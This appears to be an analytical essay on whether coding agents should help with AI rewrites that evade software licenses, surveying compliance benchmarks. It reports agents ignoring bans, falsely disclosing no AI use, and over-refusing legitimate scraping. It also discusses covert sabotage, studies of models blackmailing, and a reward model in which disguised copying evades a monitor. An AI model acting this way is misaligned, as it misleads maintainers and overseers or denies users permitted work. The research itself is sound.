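Neither work gives much support for refusing a disputed rewrite. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on high-stakes settings such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which are far from a civil dispute over a Python library. Legal interpretation can help an agent judge which outcome the precedents favor, but it can't supply a ruling that no court has made. The law also varies by country, for example on contracts that forbid reverse engineering.

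A more basic objection is that if technology enforces rules perfectly, people lose the room to test bad ones, as Zittrain (2008) warned in *The Future of the Internet*. In software copyright, Accolade and Connectix both lost at first but won on appeal, so an agent that followed the trial courts' rulings would have refused work that turned out to be lawful. The case for law-following agents, though strong when a task is clearly illegal, is therefore weak when its legality depends on a question that courts have yet to answer.

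### Users can go elsewhere

Moody also argues that refusals won't work. Users will look for workarounds, and then move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. He thinks the Chinese ones are now so good that users would lose little capability by switching. Walton was able to carry on by switching to an older Claude model. People are also building tools for the purpose. Moody describes one called REA (Reverse Engineer Anything), which helps an agent inspect an app without its source code and build a version of a feature for the user's own project.

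He is probably right about determined users. Others take whatever the default tool offers, so a refusal could still reduce casual laundering.

"Someone else will do it" is also a poor excuse for doing something wrong. In the FOSDEM talk, Ayrey objects that taking people's ideas and selling them back feels exploitative, and Nolan, playing the villain, answers that others will do it if they don't. Nolan told 404 Media that he hoped Malus would make developers think critically about their position. It takes real payments because he thought developers would dismiss pure satire.

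Open-weight models weaken the arguments for refusal that depend on its results, especially the hope of restoring copyleft's old protection, because a user whose request is refused can turn to one of those models instead. They don't weaken the argument about deception, since another model's willingness to deceive doesn't justify an agent in doing the same.

### Would the answer be the same for the GPL and for Adobe?

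An agent should apply the same principle regardless of who owns the original software. Suppose one user wants to replace a GPL library to sell a closed-source product, and another wants a free replacement for Photoshop to stop paying Adobe. If the agent treats the two requests differently, it should be able to name a relevant difference between them.

Both sides have used this test. *GPL Violation as a Service* (2026) argues that if people may use AI to turn open source software into closed software, they may also do the reverse. smcv, a commenter on Corbet's article, preferred the term "copyright-washing" to one specific to copyleft, because the question of derivative works is the same for the LGPL and a paid license.

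The main candidates for a principle give these answers:

| Principle | Closed replacement for a GPL library | Free replacement for Photoshop |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to copy protected expression without permission | Refuse if the code is derivative | Refuse if the code or the artwork is derivative |
| Refuse to make false statements about origin | Refuse the statement only | Refuse the statement only |
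| Refuse any rewrite meant to escape the owner's terms | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse whatever weakens shared software | Refuse | Help |
| Help with any lawful reimplementation | Help | Help |

Only the principle about shared software treats the two users differently because of who owns the original. The rule against escaping an owner's terms is consistent but very broad. It would have stopped anyone from writing a free substitute to avoid a license fee.

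The facts can still justify different answers. An agent was probably trained on a popular GPL library and may have it open. Adobe's source is secret, so the Photoshop user may find it easier to show that the new code is independent. But Adobe's customers may have accepted contract terms that limit how they study its programs. These differences would matter just as much if Adobe had written the library and volunteers had written Photoshop.

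Kladaric repeats a harder version of the test from the chardet thread, asking whether it would be acceptable to run leaked Windows source code through a language model and release the result as open source. He thinks the mechanism is identical to chardet's, and that people who judge the two cases differently are only choosing whom to sympathize with. He is right that the same copyright question applies to both, but he overlooks how the user got the code. chardet's license lets anyone read and modify the source, while Microsoft never gave the public permission to use the leaked code.

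People apply the principle unevenly when their own work is involved. Ronacher's example is Vercel, a web hosting company that used agents to rewrite bash, the standard Linux command shell, and then complained when Cloudflare did the same to Vercel's framework, Next.js. Next.js is under the MIT license, so Cloudflare could have copied it outright, and its rewrite didn't escape a copyleft duty. Press coverage can instead favour the people making the clones. *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* (Rao, 2026) presents the Adobe clones as a response to "exploitative pricing and practices", but that motive would be no defence if the clones copied Adobe's code.

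Someone can reject the symmetry test without hypocrisy. The Conservancy calls writing proprietary software "undoubtedly an anti-social act". On that view, helping people leave Adobe and refusing to help them escape the GPL both serve users' freedom. A free software group could reasonably build an agent that worked this way. If a company that sells one agent to Adobe's engineers, GPL maintainers and everyone else did the same, it would be taking a side in its customers' dispute, and would at least have to tell them so.

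## How should an agent answer a particular request?

An agent could handle most requests of this kind by working through five questions. No court or standards body has endorsed this procedure. It is a proposal based on the law and the arguments, and a sensible AI company might change the details. The agent would ask, in this order:

1. Does the task require a false statement, or the removal of a notice that a license requires?
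2. Is the source leaked, somebody else's secret, or behind a technical lock?
3. Does the user hold the rights, or have permission from whoever does?
4. Is the original in the workspace, or within the agent's reach?
5. Will anyone distribute the result, and what will they claim about it?

The agent does the work unless an answer gives it a reason not to. If the task includes a false statement or an unlawful deletion, the agent declines that part and does the rest. If the source is leaked, the agent usually declines to use it at all. Ownership is often enough to justify doing what the user asks. The answers to the last two questions rarely justify a refusal, but they determine how the agent should work and what it can truthfully write about the result.

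The agent should usually check for deception and stolen source first, because the right answer in those cases hardly depends on how courts eventually treat AI clean rooms. But it may have to settle ownership before that, since a user who wrote the files can delete their own notices. "Secret" should cover only code that the owner didn't let this user have, because most commercial code is kept secret and the owner's engineers work on it every day.

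The agent should keep checking its answers as it works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also requires an agent that delegates work to make sure its subagents stay within the same limits, so the agent should include any ban on reading the original in every prompt it writes for them.

### Asking about ownership

OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid a model from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should do the calculation without asking whether they plan to build one. The question "Do you hold the copyright?" is about a fact rather than an intention, but an agent that used it only to screen users would come close to breaking the rule.

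A better reason to ask is that many honest users don't know that a license change may need every copyright holder's consent. The agent can use their answer to decide whether to edit the license file or draft an email to the other contributors.

The agent should look through the repository first, and ask the user only if the answer would change what it does next. Otherwise it can state its assumption and carry on. OpenAI gives similar advice for ambiguous tasks: weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the time the user would spend answering. A wrong guess does little harm in a private experiment, but a release under the wrong license is hard to take back.

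### Eight requests

| Request | Deciding fact | What the agent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an LGPL library from its documentation, for release under MIT | The agent can do the work without opening the source | "I'll use the documentation and the library's behaviour, and I won't open its source." |
| The same, with the source open | The new code may be a derivative work | "I can port this under the LGPL now, or you can start a session without the source if you need MIT." |
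| Delete the MIT headers from vendored files | The files are still somebody else's code, and the product will ship | "The license requires these notices, but I can move them all into one file." |
| Relicense code that the user wrote alone | Nobody else holds rights in it | "I've changed the license. Copies you already released under the GPL stay under the GPL." |
| Rebuild a product from its leaked source | The owner never gave the user access | "I can't work from leaked source, but I can help you build a similar tool from public information." |
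| Write a reader for another program's file format | The aim is compatibility, and the user has a lawful copy | "I'll start with the published specification and your sample files." |
| Remove the AI co-author line from a patch | The project requires disclosure | "This project requires you to disclose AI use, so I can reword the line but not drop it." |
| Call a rewrite "clean-room" in the release notes | The agent read the original while writing the new code | "I had the original open, so I've called this a redesign and not a clean-room rewrite." |

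**The LGPL library.** Working from documentation is usually the closest an agent gets to a clean room, and the agent should help without lecturing the user. The task gets harder when the documentation leaves something out. During the chardet rewrite, one subagent looked up four optional settings in the published documentation while another went to the source code. The agent can often settle such details by running the old library and checking what it returns, as Blanchard says also happened in some of his sessions.

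A Python package normally comes as readable source, so installing the old version for testing puts the original code on the disk. Running the old version in a separate container that passes back only its output is safer. The agent should also mention that the model was probably trained on the library.

If the agent has already read the source, the answer depends on how closely the new code will follow the old. If the user wants a port that keeps the same files and routines, the agent can write it but should keep it under the LGPL, because a port is a derivative work and an MIT notice would misstate its terms. If the user wants a new design, the law is less certain. The agent should explain the risk once and recommend a fresh session that never contains the source. Deleting the files isn't enough, because the agent has already read them.

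If the user still prefers to continue, the agent can help with the new design, as long as the record shows that the source was open. A more cautious company might decline instead, but Moumoula and colleagues point out that a request for a new architecture is ordinary, so a refusal policy based on stated intent wouldn't apply to it. Under such a policy, users would mostly learn not to mention the license.

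Vendored files are copies of other people's code that a project keeps in its own repository. The MIT license requires its notice to accompany the code, but not to sit at the top of every file, so a user who wants tidier files can collect the notices in one document that ships with the product. Apache 2.0 is stricter about notices in source files, so the agent has to check each package's license before moving anything. If the code will never leave the user's machine, deleting the headers probably harms nobody, but the agent should warn the user that someone may ship the files later.

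To check that the user wrote the code alone, the agent can look at the commit history, but this shows only who submitted the code. Git attributes all 3,931 lines of chardet 7.0.0 to Blanchard, although he says he typed none of them. The agent should also look for other people's notices, and mention the employer if the repository seems to belong to a company. If it finds nothing, it should change the license without warning about laundering, because owners are free to relicense their code.

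**Leaked source and file formats.** An agent that declines to port leaked code should also decline to summarize it for another agent or consult it to settle a detail. If it offers to build something similar, it should ask what the tool needs to do, because a user who has read the leak could dictate the design from memory. The agent may not recognize a leak, particularly one that happened after its training, so it has to rely on signs such as another company's confidentiality notice. It has no reason to object to working with the files if the user works for their owner and is checking what was leaked.

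Writing a file-format reader is usually legitimate. Blanchard cites Oracle v. Rimini Street (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a derivative work must incorporate the original's copyrighted material, and that interoperability alone isn't enough. A program doesn't become a derivative of Photoshop just by opening Photoshop files. The agent should try the published specification first, then sample files, then experiments with the running program. Before it decompiles anything or breaks a digital lock, it should ask about the license terms and where the user is.

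**Disclosing AI use.** Project rules change, so the agent has to check the current version. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* used to require an "Assisted-by" line on patches made with help from AI tools. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported the end of that requirement in October. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the news site LWN as reporting that maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter.

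An agent that relied on the old rule would insist on a tag the Linux kernel no longer requires, while one that knew only about the change might leave the maintainers uninformed. The kernel's current guidance also forbids agents from adding "Signed-off-by", the line in which a person certifies their right to submit the code. An agent should leave that line to the user, even if asked to add it.

If the user insists on hiding AI use from a project that requires disclosure, the agent should leave the disclosure line in place and tell the user that it did. The user can still delete the line in seconds, but the agent will not have helped mislead the maintainers.

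AI companies should not let users override an agent's honesty about a program's origin when other people will rely on the answer. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 rules, which make honesty toward third parties a default that a user can explicitly override. OpenAI's example of an acceptable override is a satirical article with made-up statistics, which no reader expects to be true, whereas a maintainer who asks how a contributor wrote a patch expects a truthful answer.

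The chardet 7.0.0 release note, as Willison quotes it, didn't claim a clean-room rewrite, and Blanchard's process only approximated one. An agent that consulted old files should say so in the release notes, with a line such as "New design, written with an AI agent that read parts of the previous version." Moumoula and colleagues think a clean-room claim should state that nobody can enforce separation from the original source in the model's training data, even if the agent never opened that source.

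### What an honest record contains

Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* lists extensive documentation among the things that made clean rooms expensive. An agent can produce much of it as it works. If the user plans to release a rewrite of somebody else's program, the record should include:

- the original's name, version and license, and how the user got it
- every prompt and standing instruction, including those the agent gave to subagents
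- each occasion when part of the original entered the agent's context, who asked for it, and what the agent took from it
- other material the agent used, such as documentation, bug reports and test runs
- the model and its version, and whether it had probably trained on the original
- what the person in charge already knew about the original
- how many versions the agent produced, and how the user chose one
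- anything that went wrong

Blanchard's account of chardet covers most of these points and is a good model for other developers. It lists the files Claude opened and those it never opened, and critics can check both lists against the transcripts. He also admits he should have set stricter guardrails. He had pre-approved only Git commands, but the subagents reached the old code through a GitHub tool.

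He also tested whether Claude had seen the old program in training, by having it describe the program from memory without searching the web or running commands. Claude knew the general design well but got the hierarchy of detectors wrong, left several out, and invented names for three states that the code identifies only by number. The test takes little effort, and a detailed answer is good evidence that the model knows the original. A poor answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might still recall a passage when it writes similar code.

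The entry on what the person in charge knew is easy to leave out because no log captures that knowledge, but it was Pilgrim's main complaint about chardet. Recording what a maintainer already knows can't undo it, but it means critics don't have to discover it themselves.

The agent should record each event as it happens, because later summaries tend to lose the details that matter. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes storing session logs with each commit and linking them to the task that prompted the work. It suggests using AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, to make the agent keep a record of its key decisions. *TraceCoder* (2026) proposes recording which test failure led to each change in a snippet of code. That could help a reader tell a bug fix from a change meant only to make the code look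 different.

Not every reader wants this much detail. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether an AI's interaction history would affect how they review code, but they more consistently wanted to know which edits the AI made. A developer could publish a short account and keep the full log in case of a dispute, though someone tidying up their own code needs neither.

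The record should also keep responsibility separate from copyright. *Bridging the Gap* treats the person directing the work as its author, no matter how much of the code the agent wrote. That rule works well for deciding who is responsible for a mistake, but it doesn't make that person the author under US copyright law.

### How far an agent may go in objecting

An agent that objects to part of a task should tell the user, give its reason once, and offer whatever legitimate help it can. OpenAI compares a model to a conscientious employee who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines but offers to explain how to appeal or get help from a patient advocate. Similarly, a user who wants to remove the LGPL license from a library may only need to know how a closed-source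 product can lawfully include the library.

The agent shouldn't sabotage the work. Suppose it suspects that a rewrite infringes, so it quietly introduces a bug or leaves in a distinctive string that will help the original author find the copy. If its suspicion is wrong, it has damaged an innocent user's program, and they can't correct the mistake because they don't know about it. Even if the suspicion is right, every other user has reason to wonder whether the agent has done the same to them. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid models to pursue covert goals unless someone with the authority explicitly instructs them to.

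An agent should not add notices in secret, even though this looks more innocent. Suppose a user asks it to delete the license headers, and it does so but copies the text into another file without telling them. The copy may keep the user within the license, but a notice is a legal statement about who owns the code and on what terms others may use it, and the agent may have the facts wrong. It should propose the extra file and let the user decide. If the user refuses, the agent can decline to delete the headers.

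The agent also should not email the original author or open a public complaint. OpenAI explicitly rules out models acting as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. The company itself monitors for misuse. After human review, it may refer cases to the police, but only for an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe danger to public safety, and a license dispute is far less serious than that.

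The best argument for reporting is that the author may otherwise never find out, since detectors so often fail. A human engineer in the same position might feel obliged to speak up. But the engineer can investigate for weeks and be held accountable for a false accusation, while an agent may have seen only one folder for twenty minutes. Agents work on so many repositories that, even with a small error rate, they would expose many companies' private code and accuse many innocent people.

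An agent can decline to report without lying. If a maintainer asks an agent handling a pull request whether it read the original file, the agent can tell the truth or refer the question to its user, but it shouldn't deny having read the file.

### Where the procedure fails

A user can lie about owning the code. The agent can compare the claim with the license headers and the commit history, but a dishonest user can remove both before the session starts. The agent will then help with a task it would have declined had it known the truth. Demanding proof from everyone would burden honest developers, most of whom have no document to show. Asking who owns the code still has some value, because a false answer in the log is evidence that the user knew what they were doing.

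Requests are harder to deal with when users split the work across sessions. Blanchard repeats a common objection to his rewrite, that anyone could have a model describe a program's functions in one session and write a replacement in a fresh one. Hu and colleagues made rewrites in much the same way, and detectors could rarely trace them. But an honest clean room also works this way, so a specification alone gives an agent no reason to refuse.

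The agent can check whether the specification describes what the program does or how somebody else wrote it. A list of private helper functions, in order, suggests the author was reading source code. The agent can ask where the document came from, leave out the internal details, and record the origin as unknown if the user doesn't say. A provider could also link a customer's sessions, but it would have to keep and search a lot of private code, and a user could avoid the check by using a different company for each half of the task.

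The procedure's result also depends on the country. Suppose two users have accepted the same ban on reverse engineering, and each asks an agent to decompile a program to make a file reader compatible with it. In Missouri, where Davidson v. Jung applies, the ban may well be enforceable. In Munich, EU law overrides it if the decompilation meets the Software Directive's conditions. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. An agent often knows neither location, and developers publish open source code worldwide.

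An agent that applied the strictest law it could find would deny users in Munich a right that their legislature gave them. It would do better to ask where the user is, explain how the laws differ, and suggest a lawyer if much depends on the answer. The differences matter less for some questions. According to Blanchard, the German lawyer Chan-jo Jun would look beyond textual similarity and ask whether the old program's functional architecture survives in the new one, which is close to what an American court would ask under Altai.

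## What do agents do now when a license or rule stands in the way?

Coding agents seldom look for the rules that apply to their work, and they usually carry on even after seeing a rule that forbids the work. They are better at following rules that require an extra step, such as disclosing AI use. This evidence comes from tests of project rules, image rights and website terms. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often agents refuse explicit requests to evade a license or strip notices.

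### Do agents look for the rules?

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collects 455 rules on AI contributions from 102 open source communities. The rules include bans, disclosure requirements, checks that must be run before submitting, and steps reserved for a human, such as opening the pull request (the formal proposal of a change).

Yang and colleagues built RepoComplianceBench from these rules, using 106 real bug reports from 49 repositories. Each agent got a bug report and a copy of the project from before the fix, with the project's rules in place. The agent had to fix the bug and write a pull request description. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.5 and with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

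Without help, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding projects that put the rule in a file the agent loads automatically. In 242 of the 248 runs that broke a rule, the agent had never opened the file. Projects make rules easy to miss by scattering them across files. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running language models, has some of its AI rules in AGENTS.md, which agents read at the start, and others in its contributing guide and pull request template.

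Agents often don't read a project's rules even when told to. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), Dang, Goh and colleagues gave agents the web addresses of each project's contributor documents and told them to read these before starting. The agents tried in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the rules in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the agent's tools cut off long output or couldn't handle unusual characters. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in at least half of its runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4%.

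Dang and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-CC, covers 823 mandatory rules from 12 Python projects. A small program checks each rule against the agent's actions as well as the finished code. Four models, each run in two agent frameworks, attempted 500 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied, although most of their code worked. Putting all of a project's rules in one local file raised average compliance by about nine percentage points, so failing to find the rules explains only some of the violations.

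About two-thirds of the SWE-CC rules concern documentation, coding style or tests rather than provenance. But the 37 rules on AI-assisted contributions had the lowest compliance of any category, at 15% to 21% depending on the framework. Compliance rose to between 27% and 31% when the rules were in a local file. These figures are rough, because 64% of the checking programs only approximate the rule they test, and human reviewers rejected about one in eight of those they sampled.

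### Bans and disclosure rules

Yang and colleagues counted a run as a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because the project doesn't accept AI contributions. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without producing a contribution, but none counted as refusals because each time it had failed to solve the task or given up on it.

They also tried three ways of helping the agents. The first was a sentence in AGENTS.md reminding the agent that AI-assisted contributions must follow the project's policy. The second was to quote the rule itself in that file. The third was a correction after the agent had broken a rule, which named the rule and asked the agent to fix its submission, or to withdraw it if the rule was a ban.

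The ranges below run from the worst agent to the best:

| What the rule asks | No help | Reminder | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use truthfully | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Too few runs | Too few runs | 0–33% |

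The last column includes runs that followed the rule from the start.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will add to their work when told to but resist undoing it, and the results for all four agents fit that description. Their claim that more capable models are more likely to persist despite a ban is much less certain. GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its 30 banned contributions, while the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two of 30. But GPT-5.5 was also the only model that ever refused at the outset, in three of 30 runs with the ban quoted. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. An agent that never refuses in 30 runs could still have a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%.

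The scoring of bans is also harsher than it looks. No agent submitted anything to a real project, so Yang and colleagues counted a finished fix with a pull request description as a submission. An agent that fixed the bug and warned its user that the project wouldn't accept the fix would have failed, even though that would often be a good answer, since the user may want the fix for their own copy. But this doesn't excuse the agents that were explicitly asked to withdraw their contribution and kept it anyway.

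The false disclosures are the result closest to laundering. When told to disclose AI use, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes credited the work to Claude. In some runs, an agent ticked a box in the project's template stating that no AI had been used. Nobody had asked for a false statement in either case, so an agent can misstate provenance even when the user is honest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the coding tool should fill in the model's name automatically, since it already has that information. That would prevent the wrong credits, but an agent could still tick the box falsely.

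Agents can refuse when their developer tells them to. Claude Code did so after Anthropic added its rule about games. That was a different model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents give more weight to a company's standing instructions than to a rule they find in a project.

### Choosing between free and restricted material

Earlier research on licenses tested what models wrote when asked for code, not how agents behaved. LiCoEval, a benchmark that Xu, Gao and colleagues published in 2024, checked whether 14 language models gave the correct license when they produced code strikingly similar to an existing open source program. Even the best models produced such code in 0.88% to 2.01% of their output. Most models failed to give accurate license information, particularly for copyleft code. These models have since been replaced, and they could not open a license file to check.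 Minghui Zhou, who co-wrote LiCoEval, later co-wrote the RepoComplianceBench study.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on choosing an image for a hiking website, a line of T-shirts and caps, or a slide deck for investors. Each agent had a folder of 200 images, half of them public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and half copyrighted pictures from a commercial library. The two sets were matched for subject and quality, so the agent could learn an image's copyright status only by opening its metadata. Every task could be done with a public-domain image.

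Hui and colleagues tested 11 models with four versions of each request, and had 176 people do the same tasks. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a copyrighted image:

| Version of the request | Seven proprietary models | Four open-weight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
| Choose an image that copyright law allows | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
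| Hurry | 40–48% | 48–55% | 33–39% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about the rights | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

Half the images were copyrighted, so an agent that picked at random would break the rule about half the time. When the request didn't mention copyright, the open-weight models did little better than that, and people weren't much more careful. When asked to follow the rule, people nearly always did, but no model did so as reliably. The human figures are imprecise because the 176 people were split across 12 combinations of task and request, with about 15 in each.

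The proprietary models were more careful about copyright when told not to worry about it than when it wasn't mentioned. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make these models more cautious. The open-weight models did what the user wanted and broke the rule more often.

A review of 100 violations found that the agent never opened the metadata in about 45% of them. In another 25% or so, it saw the copyright notice and used the image anyway. Some of these agents lost track of which images were restricted, and others assumed the user had cleared the rights because the image was in the project folder. A coding agent could easily make the same assumption about a library in a vendor folder.

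When Hui and colleagues removed the copyright information from the metadata in a separate version of the test, many models chose copyrighted images substantially more often. This is a practical reason not to strip notices from code, because the next agent to handle the file loses the easiest way to find out how it may use the code.

Copyright-Bench tests agents on images, not code, and each image is either free to use or off limits, whereas most open source code comes with conditions. Hui and colleagues propose a software version in which agents choose between permissively licensed libraries and restrictive ones. That would be useful, but it would still test which code an agent selects and not laundering, which depends on what the agent does to code the user has already selected.

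### When the user says to ignore the rules

*ScrapeBench* comes closest to testing an explicit request for evasion. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the front pages of 1,895 popular websites. On 1,626 of these sites, scraping was explicitly prohibited by the terms of service or by robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors should leave alone. The other 269 had no explicit ban, so the test could also measure over-refusal.

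Given only the request, five of the six agents scraped nearly every prohibited site. Grok 4.2 held back on 11% of them. When the user added "Ignore the website's robots.txt and terms of use", the agents split:

| Agent | Declined on sites that ban scraping | Declined on sites with no explicit ban |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 Max, Grok 4.2 | Under 12% | About 5% or less |

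Claude was reacting to the user's wording, and whether the site banned scraping made almost no difference. Its second score shows this, though its first looks excellent on its own. If Claude handled licenses the same way, it would refuse a developer who said "ignore the old license" about a library they had written alone. It might also help a stranger who didn't use those words.

Pasting the full text of the rules into the request worked better than telling the agents to comply and leaving them to find the rules. With the text, Claude declined on 83.6% of the prohibited sites, up from 40.1%, and wrongly declined on 8.2% of the others, down from 16.4%. Linking to the rules helped little. GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service for 83% of the prohibited sites when it had the link, but complied with them on only 14%.

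Some failures came from misreading the rules. In about 70% of the violations where an agent gave a reason, it had checked robots.txt, found nothing against scraping, and then ignored the terms of service. An agent that trusts a package's top-level license makes a similar mistake.

ScrapeBench has its own limits. Some of the "violations" may not be breaches of contract, because courts don't always hold visitors to terms they never clicked to accept. The agents also had only one tool and a very short task. People doing a comparable task were more cautious than the agents on both prohibited and other sites. With no mention of the rules, they did the task on 48.9% of the prohibited sites and declined it on 38.9% of the others.

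*Evaluating Contextual Illegality* (Aka, Kwon and Kolt, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. It covers four corporate law scenarios in which circumstances make a routine action unlawful. For example, editing a document may be illegal while an investigation is pending. The best models consistently did the lawful tasks and refused the unlawful ones, although others refused too often. Reasoning models did better than others, and models did better as agents than in chat.

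The right answer to a relicensing request also depends on the circumstances, so this result suggests that a good model could learn to tell the cases apart. But corporate law is clearer than the law on AI rewrites, and RepoComplianceBench shows that agents may not look for the deciding fact even when it is in the project folder.

### The missing test

Other studies come close to testing requests for laundering. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) includes copyright among its six kinds of illegality, but its users make innocent requests. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) scores whether a model recognizes a user's illicit intent and refuses to help, but it covers the law in general rather than software licenses.

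The process behind Launder-Bench looks most like a real laundering job. Hu and colleagues had Codex, running mainly on GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrite the code, and at one stage showed it which names from the original remained so that it could remove them. Every rewrite in the benchmark's main set contains code rather than a refusal, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the agent did not refuse the requests they observed.

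That doesn't establish a refusal rate of zero, because a refusal would have failed the benchmark's entry tests, and Hu and colleagues make no claim about failed calls they didn't log. Their prompts also described a research project on provenance, which is a legitimate reason to ask. Agents also delivered all 69 copyleft rewrites in the study by Moumoula and colleagues, but those prompts never mentioned evading a license.

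The tests suggest that an agent asked to port a library probably won't look for the license unless something draws its attention to it. If the agent is shown the license text, it will take it into account more often, but far from always. It will probably add a missing notice more readily than it will abandon a finished rewrite. These are guesses about laundering requests based on similar tasks, and none of the tests included Opus 5.5, the model reportedly behind ArtCraft.

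The tests can't show how often an agent would agree to "delete the copyright headers" or "make this look independent". Agents might refuse such requests more often than they obey a project's ban, because the wording sounds dishonest, or they might treat them as ordinary cleanup. Counting refusals wouldn't be enough, because an agent can score well by refusing almost everybody, as Claude did on ScrapeBench, so a test would also need legitimate requests in the same words.

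## How could this judgment be trained and tested?

AI companies already train models to follow written rules, and they could do the same for code provenance. But the rest of an agent's training may work against such a rule, because coding agents learn much of their skill from rewards for code that passes tests, and laundered code readily passes them.

### From a written principle to behaviour

Suppose a company wants its agent to follow the principle "Never write a false statement about where code came from." Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic trained Claude on other kinds of ethical dilemma. Adapted to this principle, the process would go roughly like this:

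1. The company splits its policy into short sections, so that each one can have its own practice cases.
2. A model writes the cases. In one, a user might want release notes that call a port "written from scratch".
3. A model reviews the cases and improves them.
4. A model answers each case, with temporary instructions to reason openly about the principle.
5. A model rereads each answer beside the relevant section of the policy and rewrites it to fit better.
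6. The company fine-tunes the agent on the finished answers, which adjusts the agent so that it tends to write similar ones.
7. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

The grader can be another model. In *Constitutional AI*, an early version of the method, Anthropic had one model pick the better of two answers, trained a second model on those picks, and used the second model's scores as the reward.

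Most of the improvement came from the rewriting in step 5. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on invented scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved about 1% of the time after training on the finished answers, but 19% of the time when the team skipped the rewriting.

In a related experiment, training on about 10,000 sessions in which the model resisted temptation cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the sample answers also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training answers for code provenance should therefore show an agent declining to mislead a maintainer and explain why the maintainer is entitled to the truth.

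The most efficient training examples were chats in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. One suggested topic was a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. Training on these chats worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. A company could include chats with developers who ask whether they may relicense a rewrite.

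Later training can still undo the lesson. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that learned a set of rules and were then rewarded for answering harmful requests. The models retained the rules but generated arguments that they didn't apply, for example because a request was "about crime, but not violence". Models that had learned the reasons behind the rules became about as harmful as models that had learned only the rules.

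In Anthropic's experiments, the improvement survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. But a coding agent's training may well reward the opposite, and the agent could easily learn to justify a copy as "just a port".

A company also can't train its agent on every rule it will meet, because each open source project writes its own rules and sometimes changes them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial solution. During training, each request came with principles drawn at random from a large pool, and the model drafted an answer, criticized it against those principles and revised it. The trained model can then apply new principles supplied with a request. A coding agent could get these principles from a project's contributing guide, but current agents seldom open it.

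*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a different exercise, in which a model states the rule it follows for some type of request and earns a reward when its behaviour matches. Consistency improved even on principles left out of training. This would make an agent more predictable but would not necessarily improve its judgment. For example, an agent could say it will refuse anything involving the GPL and then do so consistently, even when the task is legitimate.

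### Why passed tests are a poor reward

Suppose an agent in training has to write a replacement for a library from its documentation and is told not to open the source. It earns 1 point if the new code passes the tests. A copy of the source always passes. Disguising a copy takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 points, while honest work takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2 and passes only if the documentation is complete.

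The developer then adds a monitor that cancels the reward whenever it detects copying. It catches 90% of plain copies but only 20% of disguised ones. With these invented numbers, the model in Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives the following average rewards:

| What the agent does | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the source | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Copies the source and disguises it | 0.9 | 0.7 |
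| Works honestly, sure that the documentation is complete | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Works honestly, with a 25% chance that it is incomplete | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the reward depends only on the tests, copying always earns the most. With the monitor, honest work earns the most when the agent is sure of the documentation, but disguising a copy earns more when the agent is unsure. Disguising a copy earns more than plain copying if it lowers the chance of detection by more than disguising itself takes off the reward. Here it lowers the chance by 0.7 and takes 0.1 off the reward.

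Similarity checkers such as JPlag would make bad training monitors because they catch plain copies but miss reorganized ones, so an agent trained against one would be practising laundering code. If the reward depends only on tests, the agent can strip notices without disguising what it did, because removing a notice doesn't make any test fail.

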